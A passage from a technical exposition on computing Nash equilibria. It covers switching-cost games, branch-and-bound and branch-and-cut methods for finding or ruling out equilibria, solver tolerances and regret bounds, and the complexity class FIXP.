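The best mixture stays at 2/3 until c reaches 3/4, and then jumps to 1, where the guard never leaves the bank. Tsodikovich and colleagues found a similar jump in a game with three hiding places, where a player who is caught loses 1, 2 or 3, depending on the place, and every switch costs c. The best fixed mixture is (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) until c reaches 55/72, and from then on the player always uses the first hiding place.

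The optimum can also move gradually as switching becomes more costly. In another of their examples, a player has a middle action that always costs 1 and two outer actions that each win or lose 200, depending on what the opponent does. Playing the outer actions equally often costs nothing on average, before switching costs. Switching between them costs 100c, and switching to or from the middle costs c. The best mixture uses only the outer actions for c up to 1/98. It uses the middle action half the time at c = 0.02, eleven twelfths of the time at c = 0.1, and all the time from c = 1/2 onwards. The change is gradual because the expected switching cost is convex in the probability moved from the middle action equally to the two outer ones.

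### Why the problem is hard

The problem is easy when α is 0 or 1. With α = 1 it is the usual linear program, and with α = 0 the player can choose any action and never switch. Liuzzi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard when α is between 0 and 1, by reducing the clique problem to it.

The game has one action for each person in a friendship network. Switching between friends is free, and switching between people who are not friends costs n⁴, where n is the number of people. The opponent tries to guess the player's action, so the expected loss is the largest probability in the player's mixed strategy x. To keep this loss small, the player has to spread the probability over many actions, but this avoids switching costs only if the people are all friends with each other. The player can achieve an objective of 1/k if the network contains k mutual friends, and Liuzzi and colleagues show that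 the minimum is above 1/k otherwise.

### The bilinear program

To remove the quadratic term, they introduce a variable yᵢ for each action, equal to the expected cost of switching from action i to the next action drawn. The problem becomes

minimise αv + (1 − α)(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)

subject to y = Sx and v ≥ Aⱼ·x for every j, where x is a probability vector.

All the constraints are linear, and the program has the form that Al-Khayyal and Falk studied in 1983. Its objective has only n products of variables, while xᵀSx can have up to n(n − 1)/2. But the constraint y = Sx links x and y, so alternate convex search can again get stuck at its starting point.

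The branch-and-bound method starts with a box in which each xᵢ is between 0 and 1 and each yᵢ is between the smallest and largest entries in row i of S. It works like Al-Khayyal and Falk's algorithm, with two changes. It splits only the range of yᵢ, which gives two new boxes instead of four, and it applies optimality-based bound tightening to both. It alternates between tightening a box and solving the relaxation again until a round raises the lower bound by less than 0.001. It discards every box whose lower bound is at least 99.9% of the best value found.

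Splitting only the y variables is enough for convergence, because the error of an envelope vanishes when either side of its rectangle shrinks to zero. Liuzzi and colleagues also tried splitting x, or both, but splitting y worked best, probably because each yᵢ depends on many x variables, so limiting yᵢ restricts all of them.

Tightening every range would require solving 4n linear programs per round. The method solves only about 0.4n (20 when there are 50 actions), for the products with the largest errors, and concentrates on the lower limits of y, which affect the bound most.

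The guard's problem with c = 0.6 shows how much tightening can do. The first relaxation ignores the switching cost completely, because the lower envelope of p(1 − p) is zero. It gives a lower bound of 0.667 at p = 2/3, where the true objective is 0.933. Tightening both limits of every variable then has this effect:

| Round | Range of p | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0.6667 |
| 1 | 0.533 to 0.933 | 0.8907 |
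| 2 | 0.650 to 0.764 | 0.9314 |
| 3 | 0.666 to 0.671 | 0.9333 |

The first round removes the second local minimum at p = 1. After the third round, the gap is about 0.000004, and the solver has not split the box.

### The experiments

The test problems model guards who check one of n places. If an attacker is at another, the loss is random, with an average of about 9.8. Random one-way roads connect the places, and the switching cost is the length of the shortest route. Liuzzi and colleagues generated ten games each with 50, 75 and 100 places, and used seven values of α from 0.3 to 0.9, for 210 problems in total. They found problems with α outside this range much easier.

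They compared their method with BARON, CPLEX and Gurobi on the 70 problems with 50 places. Every solver had ten minutes per problem and a relative tolerance of 0.1%. The table shows averages over ten problems for some of the values of α.

| α | Gap left by BARON | Gap left by CPLEX | Gap left by Gurobi | Time of the specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 7 s |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 33 s |
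| 0.7 | 14.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 18 s |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 8 s |

The specialised method solved all 70 problems, the slowest in about two minutes. The general solvers solved none of the problems with α up to 0.8. With α = 0.9, BARON solved four of the ten, CPLEX five and Gurobi nine.

To find out what made the difference, Liuzzi and colleagues ran their own program with less tightening. These are the averages for α = 0.5:

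| Tightening | Boxes | Linear programs | Time | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117,566 | 117,569 | 600 s (limit) | 4.2% |
| Light | 1,950 | 83,922 | 108 s | 0 |
| Strong | 81 | 26,669 | 33 s | 0 |

Strong tightening requires solving over 300 linear programs per box, but it removes so many boxes that the total number of linear programs also falls. This is better evidence for the value of tightening than the comparison with the commercial solvers, because the runs differ only in the tightening. The program also solved the tightening problems in parallel on a computer with 48 cores, which shortens its running times. The bilinear form probably helps as well, since even without tightening, the program's gap at α = 0.5 was smaller than those of the three general solvers.

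With 75 places, the method solved every problem in under an hour and most within ten minutes. With 100 places, it failed to solve seven of the 70 problems within three hours. All seven had α between 0.6 and 0.8, and their remaining gaps were at most 1.2%.

The approach also works on other quadratic problems, but not always in bilinear form. *A computational study on QP problems with general linear constraints* (Liuzzi, Locatelli and Piccialli, 2022) compares the bilinear form with a spectral form, which writes the objective as a sum of squares with positive and negative coefficients and relaxes only the terms with negative coefficients. On one problem with 30 variables, the bilinear version reached the 30-minute limit, while the spectral version took 0.05 seconds. On another with 40 variables, the bilinear version took 7 seconds and the spectral version reached the limit.

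They therefore use the spectral form when fewer than 40% of the eigenvalues are negative, and the bilinear form otherwise. This combination solved all 64 test problems, 63 of them within 30 seconds. CPLEX and Gurobi were usually faster on the smaller problems, but each failed to solve at least two within 30 minutes. Tightening was again essential, but here a single round per box took about as long overall as repeated rounds.

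### What the solution guarantees

Anyone can check the upper bound by calculating the guard's expected loss against each of the attacker's actions and adding the switching cost. The lower bound depends on the whole search. With a tolerance of 0.1%, this bound shows that, apart from rounding errors in the linear programs, no other fixed mixture can lower the guard's worst-case cost by more than 0.1%.

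Such a mixture need not be part of an equilibrium in fixed mixtures, despite the title of Liuzzi and colleagues' paper. In the example with c = 0.6, the burglar can break into the bank with probability 1/3. The guard then loses 2/3 on average at either place, and so prefers to stay at one and avoid the switching cost. But if the guard always stays at one place, the burglar will choose the other. For any positive c, no pair of fixed mixtures is an equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not apply, because the guard's cost is not convex in the guard's own strategy.

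An equilibrium does exist if the players can base their choices on the guard's last action. In the example, the burglar breaks into the bank with probability 1/15 if the guard was there the night before, and 7/15 if the guard was at the shop. The guard then loses 14/15 (about 0.933) per night on average with any strategy, including choosing the bank with probability 2/3 every night. Tsodikovich and colleagues proved that when both players have two actions, the player with switching costs never gains by taking their own last action into account.

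With more actions, the player who pays for switching can sometimes do better by basing each choice on the previous action than by using a fixed mixture. In one of the paper's examples, four actions form a circle, and the player can stay or move to the next action for free, but any other switch costs c. The opponent guesses whether the action's number is odd or even, and the player loses 1 if the guess is right. By staying or moving on with probability 1/2 each, the player loses an average of 1/2 per round and never pays for switching. With the best fixed mixture, the player's average loss, including switching costs, is 1/2 + c/4 for c up to 2, and 1 above that.

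Liuzzi and colleagues justify drawing each action independently by arguing that neither player wants to be predictable. But a strategy that depends on the last action can be optimal even against an opponent who has seen that action, so predictability alone is not a good reason to rule out such strategies. A better reason is that a fixed mixture is simpler to carry out, and some security applications require one.

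The best strategy that depends on the previous action is also easier to compute. If we use a variable for the frequency of each pair of consecutive actions, the switching cost is linear and the problem is a linear program with about n² variables. The problem is hard only if these frequencies must equal the products xᵢxⱼ, as they do for a fixed mixture. Dropping this requirement can only lower the minimum, so the linear program also gives a lower bound for fixed mixtures. In the game with three hiding places, this bound is about 0.994 at c = 55/72, where the minimum for fixed mixtures is 1.

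In other games the loss from using a fixed mixture can be much larger. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva studied games with non-negative payoffs in which each round's payoff can also depend on the maximising player's last action, in *The Price of History-Independent Strategies in Games with Inter-Temporal Externalities* (2024). They proved that this player always has a fixed mixture that guarantees at least a quarter of what the best strategy guarantees, and that in some games no fixed mixture guarantees more than a quarter.

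## Finding all equilibria, or showing that there are none

The guard's game has no equilibrium in fixed mixtures, and other games outside the scope of Nash's theorem may have none either. The smallest possible total regret in these games may be above zero, so the value a solver should aim for is not known in advance. A local search cannot prove that such a game has no equilibrium, or that an equilibrium it has found is the only one.

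To find every equilibrium, or show that there are none, a method has to account for the whole strategy space. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems* (Kirst, Schwarze and Stein, 2022) encloses all the ε-equilibria of a game in small boxes, or shows that there are none. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) finds one approximate equilibrium, or proves that none exists, in games where some choices must be whole numbers.

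### A game without an equilibrium

Suppose a hider chooses a point x on a road one kilometre long, and a seeker chooses a point y. The hider minimises −(x − y)² and the seeker minimises (x − y)², so the hider wants to be far away and the seeker wants to be close. Neither may randomise.

The seeker's best response is to go to x, so the seeker's regret is (x − y)². The hider's best response is the end of the road further from y, so the hider's regret is max(y, 1 − y)² − (x − y)². The two regrets add up to max(y, 1 − y)², which is at least 1/4, so at least one player has a regret of 1/8 or more. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for ε below 1/8.

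If the players take turns choosing their best responses, the seeker chases the hider from one end of the road to the other forever. This does not prove that there is no equilibrium, because best responses can also fail to converge in games that have several equilibria.

### How to discard a box

In ordinary branch and bound, one good feasible point gives an upper bound that the solver can use to test every box. This does not work in games, because the best deviation depends on the player and on what the others do. Kirst and colleagues therefore look for a separate deviation for each box. They discard a box if some player has a deviation that gives them a lower objective value than any of their strategies in the box, whatever the other players do within it.

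In the hide-and-seek game, the box where x and y are both between 0 and 1/4 contains no equilibrium. The distance between x and y is at most 1/4, so the hider's cost is at least −1/16. If the hider moves to 1, the distance is at least 3/4 and the cost is at most −9/16. The hider would therefore leave every point in the box. If we divide the square into 16 boxes of this size, the same test removes 12 of them. We can split the other four into ten smaller boxes, and the test removes all ten, which proves that no equilibrium exists.

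The algorithm keeps one list of boxes that may contain equilibria and a second list in which it looks for deviations. Both start with the whole strategy space. In the basic version, an iteration goes as follows:

1. Take the largest box from the first list and halve it along its longest side. Apply steps 2 to 4 to each half, X, for every player.
2. Among the boxes in the second list that overlap X in the other players' strategies, choose the one with the lowest lower bound on this player's cost.
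3. Use the player's strategy at the midpoint of that box as the deviation. Compute an upper bound on its cost when the others are anywhere in X.
4. Discard X if a lower bound on the player's cost in X is above this upper bound.
5. Halve the boxes chosen in step 2, so that later deviations are better.

Kirst and colleagues compute these bounds with centred forms, a kind of interval arithmetic. A centred form takes the function's value at the midpoint of a box and adds the range of changes that its slope allows. For example, y² − 8y + 18 falls from 3 to 2 as y goes from 3 to 4. Bounding each term separately gives a range of −5 to 10. The centred form starts from the midpoint value, 2.25. The slope there is between −2 and 0 across the whole box, and y is at most 0.5 from the midpoint, so the function changes by at most 1 and the range is 1.25 to 3.25. Other bounds also work if their error vanishes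 as the box shrinks.

### What the theorem promises

A second test finds boxes in which every point is an ε-equilibrium. For each player, it compares the highest possible cost in the box with the lowest cost any deviation could achieve. If the difference is below ε for every player, the algorithm accepts the box. The algorithm stops once every point in the remaining boxes is within distance τ of an accepted box. So ε limits the error in costs and τ the error in strategies.

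The discarding test needs a margin to keep all the ε-equilibria. As printed, it discards a box if a deviation is better for a player by any amount. This never discards an exact equilibrium, but it can discard an approximate one. In the hide-and-seek game, it discards a small enough box around any point, even if the point is a 0.2-equilibrium. The test should require the deviation to be better by more than ε, the margin Kirst and colleagues use in their convergence proof. Their program may also use this margin, since they report that the boxes in their first example enclose the ε-equilibria as intended.

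With this margin, the algorithm stops after finitely many steps in two cases:

- If there are no ε-equilibria, it discards every box, and the empty list proves that none exist.
- If there are ε-equilibria, it stops with an enclosure, provided that each of them has profiles arbitrarily close to it in which every regret is strictly below ε.

In the hide-and-seek game, the algorithm proves that no ε-equilibrium exists when ε is below 1/8 and finds an enclosure when it is above 1/8. The theorem does not cover ε = 1/8. In that case two profiles are ε-equilibria, with the seeker in the middle and the hider about 0.354 to one side or the other, but no profile has both regrets below 1/8.

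### A game with five equilibria

In one of Kirst and colleagues' examples, one player chooses x and the other chooses y, both between 0 and 10. The first player's cost is x²/2 − q(y)x, where q(y) = (y − 4)² + 2, and the second player's cost is the same with x and y exchanged. The first player's best response to y is q(y), or 10 if q(y) is larger than 10.

Solving x = q(y) and y = q(x) gives four equilibria, at (3, 3), (6, 6), (2.38, 4.62) and (4.62, 2.38). The fifth is (10, 10), where both players would choose higher values if they could. If the players take turns choosing best responses, they usually find only (10, 10). When the first choice is below 2 or above 6, their choices soon reach 10. From almost every start between 2 and 6, their choices never settle.

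Kirst and colleagues first split all undecided boxes evenly, with ε = 0.05, until the diagonal of every box was below a given length.

| Longest diagonal allowed | Iterations | Undecided boxes | Accepted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7,145 | 3,355 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 22,872 | 11,155 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 52,782 | 28,847 | 709 |
| 0.005 | 129,132 | 71,376 | 11,810 |

Even in the last run, two of the equilibria had no accepted box nearby. These must be (6, 6) and (10, 10), where each player's cost is most sensitive to the other's choice. The boxes in that run are about 0.0024 wide. Near (6, 6), moving one player's choice by that much changes the other's cost by about 0.059, which is more than ε.

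The full algorithm splits only the boxes that are too far from an accepted one. With τ = 0.5, it stopped after 121,520 iterations, with 64,194 undecided boxes and six accepted ones, including at least one near each equilibrium. This proves that there are no equilibria outside these boxes, but not that there are exactly five, because a cluster of boxes could contain several exact equilibria or only approximate ones.

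In another example, two firms choose the quantities of three goods. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the algorithm left 4,377 undecided boxes and five accepted ones, clustered around the game's two equilibria. The simple Python program did not use bound tightening, so a better implementation could be much faster. But the algorithm used tens of thousands of boxes for two or three variables, so it will probably scale poorly to problems with many more variables.

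These examples also do not test the nonconvex costs for which Kirst and colleagues designed the method. They describe the game with three goods as nonconvex, but the printed costs in all three of their examples are convex in each player's own strategy. Stein (2024), in *A Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Nonconvex Nash Equilibrium Problems*, lists a fourth test, a game with no equilibrium, but gives no results for it.

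### When players limit each other's choices

In a generalised Nash game, one player's choice can restrict what the others may do. If two firms share a data link with a capacity of 10 units and the first sends 7, the second can send at most 3. Duguet and colleagues study such games in which some variables must be whole numbers, and look for equilibria in which no player randomises.

They call a profile an (α, β)-equilibrium if every player's cost is at most

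α × (the lowest cost available to that player) + β,

where α is at least 1 and β is at least 0. With α = 1, this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = β. Suppose that in matching pennies the winner's cost is 1 and the loser's is 2. The loser could always reduce the cost to 1 by switching, so an (α, β)-equilibrium without randomisation exists exactly when α + β is at least 2.

In their experiments, costs are benefits with the sign reversed, so the best available costs are never positive. Multiplying a negative cost by α would make the condition stricter, so they divide by α instead. A player who could get a benefit of 100 must then get at least 100/α − β.

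Their program has a variable c for each player's cost and a variable r for the lowest cost available to that player. It minimises a number λ that must be at least (c − β)/α − r for every player. If c and r have their correct values, λ can be zero or less exactly when the profile is an (α, β)-equilibrium. The relaxation allows fractions and initially places only crude bounds on c and r. The search then works as follows:

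1. Solve the relaxation for the current part of the strategy space. Discard this part if the relaxation has no solution or the minimum of λ is positive.
2. If a variable that should be a whole number is a fraction, split the space on that variable.
3. Otherwise, compute every player's true best response. If the profile is an (α, β)-equilibrium, stop.
4. If it is not, some c is too low or some r is too high. Add a cut that corrects this, and return to step 1.

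If each player's options are fixed, each best response that the search computes gives a simple cut, an upper bound on r, because the lowest cost available to a player cannot exceed the cost of any particular strategy. In matching pennies, let x and y be 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and let the first player win if they match. For the first player, heads costs 1 + y and tails costs 2 − y, so the two cuts are r ≤ 1 + y and r ≤ 2 − y. Together they limit r to at most 1 whether y is 0 or 1. Two similar cuts do the same for the second player. In each of the four profiles, one of the players has a cost of 2, so with α = 1 and β = 0, λ is at least 1. This proves that no equilibrium exists.

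In a generalised game, the other players can make a best response unavailable, so these cuts may be invalid. Duguet and colleagues instead use intersection cuts, which Balas introduced for integer programming in 1971. When the relaxation is a linear program, its solution can be taken at a corner of the feasible set. A convex region around this corner contains no equilibrium, because the best response is still available there and r is higher than its cost. The cut goes through the points where the edges from the corner leave this region. For example, if there are two edges, with distances u and v measured along them, and they leave the region at distances 2 and 4, the cut is u/2 + v/4 ≥ 1. It removes only a triangle that contains no equilibrium.

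For linear constraints and suitable costs, such as convex ones, the method can always find a cut. If the search ends without an (α, β)-equilibrium, none exists. With fixed options, the search always ends if each player has only finitely many sets of best responses. In generalised games, the intersection cuts can become shallower and shallower, so the search may never end. A companion paper on exact equilibria, *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with rational data where all equilibria are irrational and intersection cuts alone can never reach them. If the same whole-number choices keep coming up, the search can fix them and use the simpler cuts. Under further conditions, this guarantees that the search ends.

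### The test games

Duguet and colleagues set β = 1 and looked for the smallest α, to within 0.01, for which an approximate equilibrium exists. They first tried α = 10, then raised or lowered it depending on whether there was one. When α is lowered, the search can continue with the same tree, because any part of the search space without an approximate equilibrium for a larger α has none for a smaller one.

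In the first family of games, each player sends a whole number of units through a network or stays out. An authority sets prices for the links so that traffic stays within a target and links with spare capacity are free. The authority must play an exact best response. In the second family, the players' costs are concave and depend only on their own choices, but shared constraints limit what they can choose. Each run was limited to one hour on a single processor core.

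| | Network pricing | Concave costs |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 450 | 270 |
| Players | 2, 4 or 10, plus the authority | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Size | 10 to 20 network nodes | 3, 6 or 10 whole-number variables per player |
| Solved by restarting for each α | 55 | 96 |
| Solved by the best version that keeps the tree | 73 | 103 |
| Proved to have no equilibrium with α = 10 | 3 | 26 |

In the network games, the search found an approximate equilibrium with α = 10 in 200 games, but proved in only three that none existed. The other 247 runs ended before the search had done either.

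Non-existence proofs are more practical in small games. In the companion paper, Duguet and colleagues solved 52 of 56 games with two or three players and two to five whole-number variables each, and proved that 19 of them have no exact equilibrium. These proofs took 1.6 to 663 seconds. The branch-and-prune method of Schwarze and Stein solved 21 of the same games but did not prove non-existence in any. When an equilibrium exists, a specialised method can be much faster. The companion paper's method solved 34% of 1,260 games with shared constraints within an hour, while a recent algorithm for whole-number games found an equilibrium in all of them, taking 0.066 seconds on average.

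### Which of these problems are biconvex

With two players, the total regret is biconvex if each player's cost is convex in their own strategy and the two strategies interact only through bilinear terms. It is biconvex in the game with three goods, but not in the game with five equilibria, whose costs contain xy² and x²y. With y fixed at 6, the total regret in that game is 8 at x = 2, 10 at x = 4 and 0 at x = 6, so it is not convex in x. In the hide-and-seek game, the total regret is even jointly convex, but its minimum is 1/4 instead of zero.

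The games with whole-number choices are not biconvex, because whole numbers do not form a convex set. Solving them resembles biconvex optimisation only in splitting the space and computing bounds. In the network games, the total regret would be jointly convex if traffic could be fractional, because the prices the players pay cancel out when we add up everyone's costs. The games with concave costs would not be biconvex even if choices could be fractional.

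### Why a proof of non-existence is easier to get wrong

A user can still check an equilibrium directly by computing each player's best response. In a nonconvex game, each of these computations is a global optimisation problem, but a much smaller one than the search for an equilibrium. If no player can gain by deviating, the profile is an equilibrium, regardless of any mistakes made while finding it.

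An enclosure or a proof of non-existence depends on the search having made every discard and cut correctly. One mistake can remove the only equilibrium without any sign in the final answer. In the companion paper's comparison, the branch-and-prune method wrongly discarded an equilibrium in one of the 56 games. The error came to light because there was an equilibrium to compare with.

Rounding errors are dangerous when they make a lower bound too high, because the search can then discard a solution. Duguet and colleagues discard part of the space when the minimum of λ there is above 10⁻⁵. In matching pennies, λ is at least 1 in every profile, so rounding could hardly affect the result. A proof in which many of the minima were just above 10⁻⁵ would be much less reliable. Shallow cuts are also a risk, because they may remove little more than the rounding error. In one of the companion paper's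 network games, so many shallow cuts built up that the run stopped with numerical problems.

Safe rounding can prevent these errors. In Kirst and colleagues' method, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is enough. The branch-and-cut method would need more work, because a checker would have to recompute the bound for every discarded part of the space from its multipliers and verify every cut used in that bound.

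## What a solver's tolerance means for the players

A solver that looks for an equilibrium usually stops with an objective value slightly above zero. How much this error matters to the players depends on the formulation. In one formulation, a value of 10⁻⁶ means that no player can gain more than a few millionths of the payoff range by deviating, while in another the same value allows a gain of almost 1% of that range.

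### From the objective to regret

Suppose that all payoffs are between 0 and 1 and that the solver's answer satisfies every constraint exactly. The true minimum is zero, so the objective value equals the error δ.

As shown earlier, neither player's regret can exceed δ in Mangasarian and Stone's program for two players. The same bound holds for each player in Fischer and Gupte's extension to more players.

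In the program of Černý and colleagues, δ is the largest violation ϖ, the largest product of an action's probability and its shortfall vⁱ − uⁱ(a). They prove that no player's regret exceeds δ times the largest number of actions that any player has. Since vⁱ is at least player i's best-response payoff,

regret of player i ≤ vⁱ − Σ πⁱ(a)uⁱ(a) = Σ πⁱ(a)(vⁱ − uⁱ(a)),

where the sums run over the player's actions. The two sides of the equation are equal because the probabilities add up to one. The last sum has one term per action, and no term exceeds δ. We can improve the bound slightly by lowering vⁱ to the best-response payoff. This raises none of the terms and makes the term for the best response zero, so a player with m actions has a regret of at most (m − 1)δ.

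Yaji and Bhatnagar give no bound on regret for positive values of their objective V = f + C₁. With n players and M action profiles, V = δ implies a regret of at most √(1 + nM) × √δ. The proof has four steps:

1. Under the joint distribution p, no player gains more than √C₁ by committing to an action, because C₁ includes the square of that gain.
2. Turn p into the product of the strategies, one player at a time. Start by replacing p(a) with π¹(a₁)p(a₋₁), then do the same for the second player in the new distribution, and so on. Each replacement changes the probabilities by a total of at most Eᵢ, the sum of the absolute values of player i's brackets in f.
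3. Payoffs are between 0 and 1, so a total change of Eᵢ in the probabilities changes any gain by at most Eᵢ. The regret is therefore at most √C₁ + E₁ + … + Eₙ.
4. There are nM brackets, and their squares add up to f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their absolute values add up to at most √(nM) × √f. Applying the inequality again to √C₁ + √(nM) × √f gives the bound.

For three players with three actions each, M is 27 and the bounds are:

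| Objective | Bound on regret | Bound when δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of regrets (Mangasarian and Stone) | δ | Does not apply: two players only |
| Largest violation ϖ | δ × largest number of actions | 0.000003 |
| Squared penalties V | √(1 + nM) × √δ | 0.009 |

If the payoffs range from $0 to $10,000, the second bound is 3 cents and the third is about $91.

### Why squaring costs accuracy

Most of this difference comes from the squares in V. If the players choose independently and only one of them can gain, and only by switching to one particular action, a gain of 0.001 adds only 10⁻⁶ to V, which a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ treats as zero. To guarantee a regret of at most 10⁻⁶ in the three-player game, V would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁴. Even Gurobi's default absolute limit of 10⁻¹⁰ guarantees only a regret of at most 0.00009.

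The factor √(1 + nM), about 9 here, covers the case where all the errors add up, which is usually too pessimistic. In the two-player game where V has a local minimum of 0.0199, the bound is 0.42, but each player could gain only about 0.1.

Squares make V smooth, which gradient descent needs. A solver that uses another method could add up the absolute values of the brackets and the positive gains without squaring them. The objective would still be biconvex and zero at the same points, and the first three steps of the proof would then give a regret of at most δ. With either block fixed, the problem would be a linear program.

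All these bounds assume the constraints hold exactly, but solvers allow small violations. If v₁ and v₂ in Mangasarian and Stone's program are each too low by 10⁻⁶, the objective understates the sum of the regrets by 2 × 10⁻⁶. With more players, the solver also allows an error in every equation w = yz that defines a product, and these errors can build up. Černý and colleagues attribute the small regrets left by the older complete methods to Gurobi's numerical precision.

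### Games with only irrational equilibria

In a two-player game with rational payoffs, at least one equilibrium has rational probabilities, because the remaining conditions are linear once we know which actions the players use. With three players, the conditions contain products of probabilities, and every equilibrium may have irrational probabilities. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) gives this example, in which each player chooses A or B. The cells list the payoffs of the first, second and third players.

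| First and second players | Third chooses A | Third chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B, A | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| B, B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

Let x, y and z be the probabilities with which the three players choose A. The advantage of A over B is

- 2y − yz − 1 for the first player,
- 1 − x − 2z + xz for the second,
- 3xy − 1 for the third.

Orzech and Rinard show that no player can use a pure strategy in an equilibrium, so all three expressions must be zero. Eliminating x and y leaves z² + 3z − 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is z = (√13 − 3)/2. The only equilibrium is therefore irrational, at about x = 0.566, y = 0.589 and z = 0.303.

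These rounded values are not an equilibrium. With them, the second player gets 0.000502 less from A than from B. This player chooses A with probability 0.589, so always choosing B would gain them 0.589 × 0.000502 = 0.000295678. That gain is the player's regret, and the other two players' regrets are smaller. More decimals would reduce the regret, but no finite number of them would make it zero.

In *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, Orzech and Rinard (2026) prove that for every n from four upwards, there is an n-player game with integer payoffs and two actions per player that has exactly one equilibrium, and its probabilities cannot be written using only arithmetic and roots. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the proof when given a statement of the result, and Orzech and Rinard checked it and wrote it up.

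One can still describe such a probability as a root of a polynomial, but the polynomial may be huge. In these games, its degree is the number of ways to rearrange n objects so that none stays in its place, which is 9 for four players, 44 for five and 1,334,961 for ten. None of its coefficients is zero. The degree is this high because the n equations that make the players indifferent have many complex solutions. In a typical game, there is one for each way of pairing the equations one-to-one with the players' probabilities so that no player's equation is paired with that player's own probability, which does not appear in it. For three players there are two such pairings, so the example above needs only a square root.

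### A small regret far from any equilibrium

Rounding a true equilibrium is harmless because every profile near an equilibrium has small regret. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and no probability is off by more than h, no player's regret exceeds h times the total number of actions of all the players. However, a profile with small regret can still be far from every equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, therefore distinguish a profile that is almost at equilibrium, where nobody can gain much by changing strategy, from one that is near an equilibrium, where the probabilities are close to those of a true one.

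Two players are enough to see the difference:

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 0.9999996, 0.9999996 | 0, 1 |
| **defect** | 1, 0 | 0.0000004, 0.0000004 |

A player always gets 0.0000004 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, and they get almost nothing. If both cooperate, each has a regret of only 0.0000004. Suppose a solver looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and requires the regrets to sum to zero, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. It would accept mutual cooperation and report a total payoff of about 2, while the total at the only equilibrium is 0.0000008.

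In this game, a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would keep the solver's answer close to the true equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that every two-player game has such a tolerance, and that the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the required precision.

With more players, the necessary tolerance can be far smaller than any number in the payoff table suggests. The following chain of bets has only payoffs of 0 and 1:

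1. Two players play matching pennies, so each chooses heads with probability 1/2.
2. Another player, W, bets either that both of them choose heads or that a further player, Z, does. W gets 1 if the bet is right. Z gets 1 for choosing heads when W bets on the pair, or tails when W bets on Z.
3. If Z chose heads with a probability above 1/4, W would always bet on Z, and Z would always choose tails. If the probability were below 1/4, W would always bet on the pair, and Z would always choose heads. In equilibrium, the probability is therefore exactly 1/4.
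4. A second W and Z, who bet on the same pair, give another player who chooses heads with probability 1/4. The two Zs take the place of the original pair, and the next round gives 1/16. Further rounds give 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on.

After six rounds, the last Z chooses heads with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If we add a player who can take a free bet that pays 1 when this happens, that player always accepts in the only equilibrium. A profile in which the new player always refuses has a regret of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but its probability of accepting is wrong by 1, the largest possible error.

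Etessami and Yannakakis use repeated squaring in the same way, but in a game with only four players. The game's size grows polynomially with the number of squarings, while the number of digits in the regret doubles with each one. With three players, a profile with tiny regret can be at a distance of almost 1 from the equilibrium. No tolerance a solver could use in practice would rule out such profiles.

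### The class FIXP

Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is not in PPAD, because the solutions of a PPAD problem must be finite strings. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore defined FIXP, a class of problems that ask for a fixed point of a continuous function computable by a short sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, maxima and minima, with rational constants. The rule in Nash's proof, which adds a player's gains to the probabilities and divides by one plus the sum of the gains, is such a function, so finding an equilibrium is in FIXP.

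A small example is F(z) = 1/(3 + z) for z between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, z(3 + z) = 1, which rearranges to z² + 3z − 1 = 0, the equation from the three-player game. The fixed point is therefore the third player's equilibrium probability, (√13 − 3)/2. The function uses only one addition and one division, but its fixed point is irrational.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete, so every problem in FIXP can be translated into such a game. They also proved that FIXP becomes PPAD if the function can use only additions, maxima and multiplication by constants. The extra difficulty therefore comes from multiplying or dividing variables by each other.

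The two kinds of approximation also apply to fixed points: a point can be almost fixed, meaning that the function hardly moves it, or it can be near a fixed point. For F these are nearly the same. At z = 0.3, F moves the point by about 0.0030, and the fixed point is about 0.0028 away. For Nash's rule they can be very different. When the last player in the chain of bets always refuses, the rule raises the probability of accepting from 0 to only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, although the fixed point is at 1.

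Finding an almost fixed point of Nash's rule is equivalent to finding an ε-equilibrium, a problem in PPAD. Finding a profile near an equilibrium appears to be much harder. Etessami and Yannakakis relate it to the square-root sum problem, which is deciding whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given whole numbers. They construct a three-player game with a single equilibrium, in which one action has a probability of either 0 or almost 1, depending on the answer. A method that found this probability to within 0.4 would therefore solve the square-root sum problem. When they wrote, researchers had been asking since the 1970s whether that problem was even in NP. The best general upper bound they knew for finding a nearby profile was PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

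Not every user needs a solution close to an exact equilibrium. In their earlier slides, *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points* (2007), Etessami and Yannakakis acknowledge the argument that almost fixed points are good enough for many applications in economics. Regret is the right measure for recommending strategies that the players have little reason to abandon, but a small regret is not enough to predict how often players will choose an action in equilibrium, or what they will earn.

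### Checking an output

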